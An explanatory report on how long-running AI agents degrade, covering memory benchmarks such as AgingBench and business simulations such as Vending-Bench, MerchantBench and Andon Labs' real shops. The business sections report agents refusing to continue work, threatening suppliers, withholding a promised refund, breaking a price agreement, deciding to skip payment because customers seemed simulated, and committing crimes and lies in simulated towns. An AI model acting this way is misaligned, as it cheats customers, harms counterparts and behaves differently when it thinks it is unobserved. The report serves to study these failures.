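Laban and colleagues, who ran the multi-message test, recommend restarting a conversation that has gone wrong. According to The Decoder, the user asks the model to summarise all the requests so far and pastes the summary into a new conversation. They did not test exactly this method, but they tested similar ones on four of the six tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
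|---|---|---|
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in the first message of a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. A new conversation did much better, presumably because it contained none of the model's earlier wrong answers. But the last three rows all assume a complete list of the requests. A summary by the model may leave something out, just as an agent's notes can lose facts between sessions, so the user should check it before restarting.

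In DELEGATE-52 and SlopCodeBench, the model already began each step in a new session, so restarting would not have helped. The errors were in the document or the code, which carried over into each new session.

Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem either. For GPT-4o, it reduced the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole instruction came in one message. When the instruction was split across several messages, a gap of about 30 points remained. One different word in an early answer can lead to a different guess, and all later answers build on that guess.

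Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with tools that let them change part of a file instead of rewriting the whole document. The models preserved 6 points less on average with the tools than without them. With the tools, they had more text to read and still often rewrote the files themselves. GPT 5.4, which used code for more of its edits, lost only 3 points. The harness was basic, so better software might reverse the result.

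For documents, practitioners who spoke to IT Brew suggested saving the output of every stage, comparing word counts and having experts review the text at critical points. They gave no test results for these checks. In the DELEGATE-52 data, missing content, which a word count can detect, accounted for 70% or more of the loss in two of the weakest models but only about a quarter in the Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the loss in the Claude models was content that was still there but wrong, such as a changed amount in a ledger, which a word count would not detect. Checking that the amounts still add up to the original total would catch many such errors, and saved copies would let the user go back to the last correct version.

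When Orlanski and colleagues gave coding agents a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. Code quality started higher, but in most cases it still declined at about the same rate. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints, 18 instead of 29, though some of that difference may be chance.

Automated tests can catch an addition that breaks an earlier feature, but SlopCodeBench shows that a program can pass its tests while its code becomes more repetitive and harder to extend. To catch that, a team also has to measure duplication and complexity after every change. SlopCodeBench hides its tests from the agents, so it does not show how much an agent would gain from running them.

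## Agents that carry memory from session to session

Many agents keep a memory of past sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Each session starts with a new conversation, which prevents the errors that build up within a long one. But the memory changes after every session, and the agent's answers depend on it as much as on the model. An agent can therefore answer a question correctly in session 8 and get it wrong in session 50, even though its model hasn't changed.

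A memory system typically works in three stages. After each session or exchange, it stores a record, such as the exact text, a list of facts, or a new summary that replaces the old one. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves the records that seem relevant, and the language model uses them to answer. In many systems the language model also writes the records, so it has to select what to keep before the user asks a question.

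*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which tests how the answers of agents with memory change over 50 to 200 sessions. The researchers, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, published the paper in May 2026 and revised it heavily in November. The November version tests ten memory systems with six models. An early copy of the project page reports an 85% drop in recall over ten sessions, but that figure comes from the May version, which used different models and mostly short runs.

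### Four ways a memory can fail

AgingBench separates four mechanisms by which an agent's memory gets worse.

Compression is the loss of details when a system shortens or rewrites its memory. The project page gives the example of a software project that must use PostgreSQL 15 unless a named manager approves another database in writing. After several rewrites, all that remains in the agent's summary is that the project "uses a relational database stack". When a user asks for MongoDB, a different database, the agent agrees to set it up.

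Interference occurs when the right fact is still in the store, but similar entries keep the search from finding it. One simulated user mentions early on that her library membership number is 46912, and later mentions her uncle's and her cousin's numbers. When she asks for her own, the search may return one of theirs.

Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent uses an outdated value. For example, a user who worked at a coworking space called ZenCubicle in session 8 has moved to WhimsyHaven by session 100, but the agent still names ZenCubicle when asked where the user works. As in concept drift, the right answer to the question has changed, but here the user told the agent about the change.

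Maintenance failures come from something an operator does to the agent. For example, the operator may replace the model that writes the memory with one that deletes notes the old model would have kept. If another company hosts the model, that company may replace it without the operator knowing.

### Fifty sessions with an invented user

Each test history, or timeline, is a series of dated conversations between an assistant and an invented user, such as a researcher tracking experiments or a developer changing a program. Zhu and colleagues adapted the conversations from an older memory test and removed anything that could answer the test questions. A program then inserts short exchanges that state facts. Each timeline has 12 basic facts, and each has 12 competing facts, such as relatives' library numbers. Other values change repeatedly. The memory system receives the sessions in order, and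 nothing marks which exchanges matter.

In the main experiments, the user states all the basic facts in the first eight sessions. The agent then answers the same questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The researchers freeze the memory at each checkpoint so the questions don't change what the agent remembers.

The generator tracks every fact and change, so it can work out the right answer for each checkpoint. A simple rule marks an answer correct if it gives the recorded name or number with at most two extra words. This avoids the errors of language-model judges, which distorted the comparisons between languages. Zhu and colleagues checked the rule and found that it scored about 0.3% of answers wrongly. GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, but it answered 99% correctly when it could read the whole history, so nearly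 all of the questions can be answered from the history.

For every few values that change, the timelines also include controls, which are values the user states once and never updates. The agent gets the same kind of question about both. If it fails only on the changing values, the updates are the likely cause.

To test maintenance, the researchers run the same timeline twice. In one run, they replace the model that writes the memory, starting at session 30, and keep the same model for answering questions. In the other, they change nothing. Suppose 80% of the early facts are still in memory at session 50 without the replacement and 60% with it. The maintenance loss is then 0.20. Without the unchanged run, a tester might blame the replacement for all the missing facts, including the 20% that the memory would have lost anyway.

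### Replacing one stage at a time

A wrong answer does not show which stage of the memory failed. To find out, the researchers ask the same questions under three conditions and compare the accuracies:

- P1: the agent works as it normally does.
- P2: retrieval is perfect. The model receives every item in the agent's own store that contains the right answer or one of its rivals.
- P3: the evidence is perfect. The model receives the original exchanges that stated the answer and its rivals, whatever the agent stored.

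In P2 and P3, nothing tells the model which item is the right one. The differences give an error for each stage:

read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

utilization error = 1 − P3.

The three errors add up to 1 − P1, the agent's total error rate. The invented accuracies below show why the breakdown is useful.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P1, as it normally works | 55% | 55% |
| P2, perfect retrieval | 65% | 90% |
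| P3, perfect evidence | 95% | 95% |
| Read error | 10 points | 35 points |
| Write error | 30 points | 5 points |
| Utilization error | 5 points | 5 points |

Both agents get 45% of the questions wrong. Better search could raise Agent B's accuracy to 90%, but Agent A's only to 65%, because most of Agent A's errors involve facts it never stored in a usable form.

Something similar happened in one of the real timelines. The user has a budget app called PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Somebody called Alex has an app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, the researchers asked which bank the user's app works with, and six of the seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank.

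One of the six systems was plain retrieval, which saves every exchange word for word and searches for the ones closest in meaning to a query. Its search found both banks but missed the exchanges showing that CoinWatch was Alex's. It and two other systems answered correctly with perfect retrieval. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from conversations, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had stored nothing that linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. No search could have recovered these details because they were not in its memory. Mem0 and two systems based on summaries answered correctly only when the model saw the original exchanges.

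Some systems give the model their whole memory without a search step, so the researchers can't run P2 on them. Instead, they check whether the right answer appears anywhere in the memory text.

The measured utilization error is probably an underestimate, because perfect evidence is tidier than what an agent normally sees. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the error was at most 3% at session 50 in each of the six systems that the researchers compared. When they mixed the same evidence into the material that the agent would normally have seen, the error stayed at 2% for plain retrieval but rose to 13% for a running summary and 20% for Mem0. A cluttered memory can therefore cause mistakes even when the model has the right evidence.

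### What the memory systems lost

The table shows the losses (lower is better) for six of the ten systems at session 50. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and the second is for the newer GPT-6 Luna. In systems that use a model to write the memory, the same model also answered the questions.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
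|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.54 | not applicable |
| Notebook that the model edits after each session | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.06 | −0.21 / 0.18 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.13 | −0.03 / 0.24 |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.07 / −0.01 |
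| Mem0 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.35 | −0.01 / 0.01 |
| SimpleMem | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Compression loss is the share of basic facts no longer in the agent's memory. Interference loss is the drop in accuracy since session 8 on facts still in memory. Revision loss is the share of changing values for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.

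Plain retrieval lost no facts, since it never deletes anything, but its accuracy with GPT-6 Luna fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50 as more similar entries competed with the right ones. The summary that the model rewrote after each session lost 88% of the facts with GPT-4o-mini and 56% with GPT-6 Luna.

Some of the low figures are misleading. The system that keeps only the latest session in full had a revision loss of 0.04 with GPT-6 Luna, the lowest in the table, but the measure counts only answers that name a wrong version, not those where the agent has lost the value altogether and says it doesn't know. The same system had a maintenance loss of about zero, probably because it lost 97% of the facts even without a replacement, so few remained that a replacement could affect.

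For the notebook, the effect of replacing the model depended on which model took over. When GPT-4o-mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18 percentage points more of the facts than in the paired run. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the notebook retained 21 points more. Each figure is an average over 18 timelines with a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, so both effects are probably real. The 24-point loss for the summary is less certain, with a standard error of about 12 points. Operators usually switch to a newer model, which helped the notebook in this test. The risk is greater for those who switch to an older or cheaper model to save money.

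### How one fact disappeared

In session 4 of one timeline, the user says she is loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. She never mentions it again, but in later sessions she talks about the brands that her neighbour, a colleague and an old roommate prefer.

GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary. At session 8, the summary was 340 words long, and the line about VelvetEssence was 40% of the way through it. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words, and the line was 93% of the way through. If a summary was well over the harness's length limit, the model got one chance to shorten it, and then the harness cut off the end. Every summary from session 31 to session 35 was too long, and one of those cuts removed the brand. At session 35, the agent replied that the brand was not specified.

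GPT-4o-mini, which kept a notebook, failed sooner. It recorded the brand VelvetEssence as a store. By session 12, its only note about cosmetics was that the neighbour's favourite was MoonAura, and the agent named MoonAura as the user's favourite. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. From session 40 on, the agent confidently named the roommate's brand instead.

The second failure is harder for a user to notice because a wrong brand name looks like any other answer. When the agent says it doesn't know, the user knows to repeat the fact. An operator who counts only how often the agent declines to answer would think the notebook had recovered after session 30.

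### Values that keep changing

In separate timelines of 200 sessions, the researchers varied how often a value changed. They asked GPT-6 Luna what the current value was and how many different values had appeared so far. The agent used either plain retrieval or the whole history, without a memory system.

| Values so far | Current value, plain retrieval | Current value, whole history | Number of values, plain retrieval | Number of values, whole history |
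|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 69% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 0% | 6% |

Plain retrieval found the current value almost every time until a value had more versions than one search could return. After that, the search results often left out the current version. Accuracy on values that never changed stayed at 96% or higher, so the length of the history did not cause the failures.

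Counting the versions was much harder, because the agent needs all of them. With 30 versions, the model got the count right only 6% of the time, even when given the whole history, so a larger store or a better search would not solve this. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such values in a structured form that the system updates whenever the user reports a change. For a household budget, the system could store the running total as a number and subtract each purchase, so that the model never has to reconstruct the total from fifty conversations.

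### What a better model can repair

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna greatly improved some memory systems but did little for others. The table shows accuracy on the basic facts at session 50, with Claude Haiku 5.5 included for comparison.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
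| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 7% | 2% | 8% |

A better language model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. In the notebook, it writes, changes and deletes the notes, so a better model preserves more facts. In plain retrieval, a separate embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, determines which exchanges the search returns. A better language model can write better queries and read the results more carefully, but it doesn't change how the search ranks exchanges. SimpleMem uses the language model to plan its searches and check the results, and its interference loss fell from 0.29 to 0.11 with the newer model.

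The system in the last row seems to contradict this explanation, because the language model writes its summaries, but the summarising task is probably impossible for any model. The model is told to preserve every name, number and date, while the harness limits the summary to about 2% as many words as the history it covers. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 91% of the questions correctly at session 8, when there was little to summarise, and 8% at session 50. The notebook's instructions set no overall word limit, so some of its advantage over the summaries may come from having more room.

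A more elaborate memory system is not necessarily better. A-Mem, which writes a note for every message and keeps revising related notes, cost at least $18 in model fees for 18 timelines with GPT-6 Luna, compared with $1.30 for plain retrieval. Its interference loss was 0.36, practically the same as plain retrieval's 0.37.

The newer models were most accurate when they had no memory system and were given the full history. This takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole history for each question. AgingBench histories range from about 120,000 to 450,000 tokens, and a real user's history would eventually exceed any context window.

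### Why direct questions flatter the agent

Most AgingBench questions take a form like "Who is my current nutritionist?", which makes it clear that the agent needs a stored fact and gives it good search terms. The test also helps by instructing the agent to use the most recent version of anything that has changed, and by reminding it once to search first if it has a search tool but answers without searching.

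Because people ordinarily ask agents to do work, Zhu and colleagues also wrote some questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist about a meal plan. The agent has to realise that the email needs the nutritionist's name, look it up and use it. A draft addressed to "[name]" fails. The PostgreSQL example is even harder because a request to set up MongoDB contains no hint that an old rule forbids it, so an agent that could recite the rule when asked could still break it.

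*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that the leading older memory tests ask questions about long conversations, and calls it an open question whether good scores on them carry over to tasks. Testers can check this by asking the agent about a fact and, at the same checkpoint, giving it a task that depends on that fact. If the agent answers the question but fails the task, the fact is in memory but the agent isn't using it.

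### How far the results apply

The timelines are synthetic and much denser than real life. The main test packs the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, so a changing value, such as the user's coworking space, has 24 versions and changes about every other session. In the 200-session timelines, plain retrieval almost always gave the current value when there were ten versions or fewer. Its revision loss of more than 0.5 in the main test is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform for a user whose circumstances change twice a year. The losses are more useful for comparing memory systems under the same conditions than for predicting how often an agent will be wrong.

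The six models are mostly small, cheap versions, the kind many companies would choose for an assistant that has to process every conversation. Larger models would probably keep better notebooks, but they would not improve the ranking in plain retrieval, for the reason already given. Each system's average comes from 18 timelines, and some conversations appear in several of them, so the standard errors are probably somewhat too small.

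Tests that measure time in sessions also miss what happens to software over months. In AgingBench, the memory system always runs as designed. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of real software development with coding agents, describes "silent memory death", in which an index or server behind the memory stops working but everyone keeps trusting the memory. It recommends health checks and alarms like those engineers use for other infrastructure. A simple check would be to store a few invented facts in the agent's memory and ask for them every day. This would reveal a dead index at once and a gradual loss within weeks.

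### A 42% fall that nobody measured

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, projects a much larger decline from simulations. The task success rate of groups of cooperating agents falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%. These figures, which the paper's table calls "projected", come from 847 simulated workflows that Rath modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The labels that decide whether a simulated answer is correct are also synthetic.

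The 42% also comes from comparing two groups of simulated systems, rather than the same agents before and after. Rath scored each system on a stability index, which combines 12 measures such as how consistent its answers are and how often a person has to step in. He then compared systems that scored below 0.70 with systems that scored above 0.85. Grouping them this way builds part of the result into the comparison. For example, the low-scoring group needed 0.98 human interventions per task and the high-scoring group needed 0.31, but the rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures used to form the groups.

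The paper reports that every difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. In a simulation, that shows only that the differences are too large to come from the simulation's own random variation, not that its assumptions match real agents. Readers could easily miss this because the limitations section refers to data from financial services and to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, although the methods section describes both the workflows and the periods as simulated.

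A simulation can still suggest what to test. Rath proposes summarising an agent's history at regular intervals and discarding the rest, which reduces drift by 52% in his simulation. In AgingBench, where real models wrote the summaries, the two systems that worked this way lost between 56% and 97% of the facts. Both results could be right, because Rath's index measures stable behaviour rather than recall of facts. An operator who adopted the remedy because of the simulated result would still need to check what the summaries leave out.

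## Agents left to run a business or a town

AgingBench checks an agent's memory by asking questions about past sessions. Other tests give the agent a job, such as running a shop, and leave it alone for months of simulated time. The agent must keep ordering stock and paying bills, and a bad decision in March can leave it short of money in June. Testers score the agent by how much money it has at the end. A low score can mean that the agent lost track of what it was doing, or that it worked steadily throughout but made poor business decisions.

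### A vending machine and $500

The best-known of these tests began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent looked up wholesalers online and ordered stock by email, and another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about them. A helper agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the choice of products, the weather and the day of the week.

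Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens at any time, but it could write notes to make up for that. A run ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. One person who had not seen the task before also did the same job for five hours.

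| | Average | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The person's run lasted 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 124, so the totals cover different periods. The person gained about $5 per day and Claude about $14.

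### How the runs broke down

Most failures began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. The helper agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. The agent could have just checked again later, but it looked for a bigger problem instead.

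In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It refused every later prompt to continue. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which has no effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It threatened the supplier with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure, then resumed selling more than 800 messages later, after it noticed the date on an old email.

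The limit on how much of its record an agent could see seems to have had little to do with when it stopped selling. The oldest messages drop out once a run passes 30,000 tokens. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the record filled up and the day sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its record was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its record filled up.

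That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but filled its record only on day 111. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81. Even 0.81 would not show that a full record causes failure, since a model that writes more each day fills its record sooner and also gets through fewer days before its messages run out. A separate experiment by Backlund and Petersson is more convincing. They gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of recent history, and it did worse with more. Lack of space was therefore probably not the main cause of failure, though this experiment tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting.

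### What an average of five runs hides

Only three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs increased its net worth. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,370. Someone who hired this agent to run one machine would get only one run and could easily make no profit, which the five-run average of $2,218 does not show.

If a share f of runs collapses, the collapsed runs average c and the others average s, then

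average = (1 − f)s + fc.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet collapsed in 40% of its runs. Those runs averaged about $490, while the others averaged about $3,370. Preventing the collapses would have raised the overall average by about half without making the agent any better at business.

The final balance can understate how badly a run failed. The worst run ended with $476, which is the starting money minus twelve daily fees. That is more than GPT-4o's average, because an agent that gives up early spends very little. The balance also leaves out the threats that an agent sends to suppliers. Testers therefore need to record whether the agent was still working at the end as well as how much money it had.

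Five runs give only a rough idea of how often a model collapses. A model that collapses in 20% of runs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through five without a collapse. A model with no collapses in five runs could still have a collapse rate of up to 45%, the 95% upper confidence limit found by solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05. Two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Claude failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs and o3-mini in one of five, a difference too small to show that o3-mini is more reliable. The single human run is even weaker evidence of how often people would fail.

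### A full year with hostile suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs its machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. The score is the final bank balance, again averaged over five runs.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. By mid-2026 newer models had overtaken them. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), which shares the paper's title, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

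Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an even higher figure, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In this version of the simulation, three models ran competing machines and could email one another, so the result does not show how much Opus 5 would earn alone.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's balance. The estimate is not a measured result from a human player.

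A model can also raise its balance, and therefore its ranking, through untrustworthy conduct. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but did not pay, which left it with slightly more money. In the three-way competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which probably encourages such behaviour.

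### An online shop and twenty machines

The simulated businesses have since become more demanding. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. An agent can offer up to 50 products at a time, chosen from 98,843 real listings on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba. When a customer orders, the agent pays the supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews can come later still, and they lower the shop's star rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells. To do well, an agent must connect a bad review with a product it may have chosen weeks earlier.

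The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs for each combination. ReAct is a minimal harness, and Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. A simple program with fixed rules and three people with no experience of online selling also ran the same shop. In the table, activity is the share of twice-daily decision points at which the operator acted, measured over its least active 30 days.

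| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Share of human average | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 24% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 19% | 99% |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 9% | 11% |

The best set-up earned 27.3% of the human average. Its lead over the next one is uncertain because it is less than 7,000 yuan, while the average of its three runs has a standard error of about 19,000 yuan (their standard deviation was 55% of the mean). Qwen is also Alibaba's own model. The harness had a large effect, with Qwen3.7-Max making almost three times as much in Hermes as in ReAct.

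Many agents failed by gradually doing less, and few of the failures resembled the dramatic ones of 2025. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes acted at 62% of decision points in the first quarter of the year and 37% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points.

Others acted on false beliefs that they had saved in memory. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max stopped filling empty places in the shop because it had a false memory that the test would end on day 285. It noticed the mistake only after that day had passed. AgingBench shows how such errors get into an agent's memory, and in this simulation they also cost the agents money.

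*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days. The machines share a warehouse, each restocking visit costs 35 yuan, and products expire. A program that follows standard inventory rules turned the starting 40,000 yuan into 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs matched the program.

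All 15 runs made a profit, but in 13 of them assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. The researchers warn that demand and stock levels also changed between those periods, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents got worse. But some agents failed to learn from their mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. It corrected the order, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168.

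### Stability or business skill

An agent's total profit depends on both how well it keeps going and how good its decisions are. In 2025, collapses lowered average scores so much that a high score mostly required an agent to keep going. No run in *AutoVend* lost money, so the differences in profit between its models come mainly from which products they chose, how much they stocked and how often they paid for a visit.

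In *MerchantBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal harness worked steadily but earned less than a fifth as much as beginners did. It acted at 99% of decision points even in its least active month, and the standard deviation of its three results was only 3.3% of their mean. The fixed-rule program also never stopped working, and it earned even less. Both fell short because they made weak business decisions, not because they became unstable.

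Claude Opus 4.8 may be another example. It scored so far below Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the test. Petersson attributes the fall to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training that taught business skills, though this is his interpretation of Anthropic's documentation rather than an experimental result. If he is right, the lower score isn't evidence that Opus 4.8 is less coherent over long tasks.

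Some agents still collapse. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online business through a simulated year five times. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs, and two GPT-5.5 runs failed as early as day 17, before any sales revenue had come in. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

Testers can learn more from these runs by reporting the share that collapse separately from the earnings of the runs that don't. To check whether accumulated history causes a slow decline, they can hand the shop to a fresh copy of the agent halfway through the year, with the same cash and stock but without the old notes.

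### Real customers

Simulated businesses, like simulated driving, contain only the difficulties that their designers thought of, so Andon Labs also gives agents real businesses to run. In Project Vend, carried out with Anthropic, Claude ran a vending machine. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven machines by then, and six different models had used them to sell more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people. At a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, one agent ran the shop while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reported that the business, which started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

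Petersson says that agents struggled with the first real vending machines but did acceptably about six months later, and that Andon Labs eventually found the task too easy for them. It moved on to a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The agents running the shop and the café advertised jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired staff.

These businesses have mostly done badly. Between early March and 22 June 2026, the San Francisco shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent. The slides for Petersson's talk show that the shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on the language models that ran it. *AutoVend*'s totals leave out model costs, which used up 92% of the real shop's revenue. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café paid suppliers $15,000 and took in $9,000.

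Some of the trouble came from customers. The first version of Vending-Bench simulated them with a formula that responded to prices, so they could not ask for anything. At the café in Stockholm, a customer emailed to say they had a 99% discount, and the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini at the café, was much harder to trick, but it also turned down a possibly worthwhile offer from a person who claimed to have 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café in return for something free.

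GPT-5.5 also made a reasoning mistake about the café's opening hours. When Andon Labs asked it to justify them, it answered that they were the best ones because the sales records showed no purchases at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. An agent that runs a business for months produces much of the evidence it later learns from, so that evidence can make a poor early choice look like a good one.

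The café's results improved a little after GPT-5.5 took over from Gemini, but this does not show that GPT-5.5 is the better manager. Gemini ran the café just after it opened, when newspaper coverage brought unusual attention, and GPT-5.5 ran it under different conditions. To compare the two fairly, Andon Labs would have needed two similar cafés open at the same time, one run by each model.

According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from real deployments and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. But an agent may still recognise a more detailed simulation as a simulation. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A tester cannot tell from this run whether the model would also cheat a real customer.

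Long-running agents have also caused problems inside AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after several incidents.

### Turning one incident into 25 trials

In June 2026 a radio station that Gemini ran for Andon Labs played "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, at a listener's request. The station apologised on air when other listeners complained. One incident at one station is not enough evidence to estimate how often such a failure would happen or to tell whether another model would do better.

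Andon Labs' solution is to copy a real business at a chosen moment, along with the agent's whole history, and continue from there in simulation. Petersson reports that agents show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation in these simulations, especially in the first few exchanges. His team repeated the song request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning but still played it.

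Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time, but by the rule of three, 25 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. All the trials also began from the same moment at the same station, so they measure the response to this one request, not how often a station would broadcast something offensive in a year.

### Five towns

An agent in a business test usually works alone, but in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents share a simulated town for 15 days and can affect one another. The researchers work at Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and the agents have over 120 tools. Some of these let them punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the town's rules forbid all three. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or if the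 others vote to remove it.

The five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth had a mixture of the four models.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Self-government | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 18 |
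| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate activity, some real disagreement | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, most of them early | Most active, but close to deadlock | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Frequent violence and arson | A few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes | 0 |

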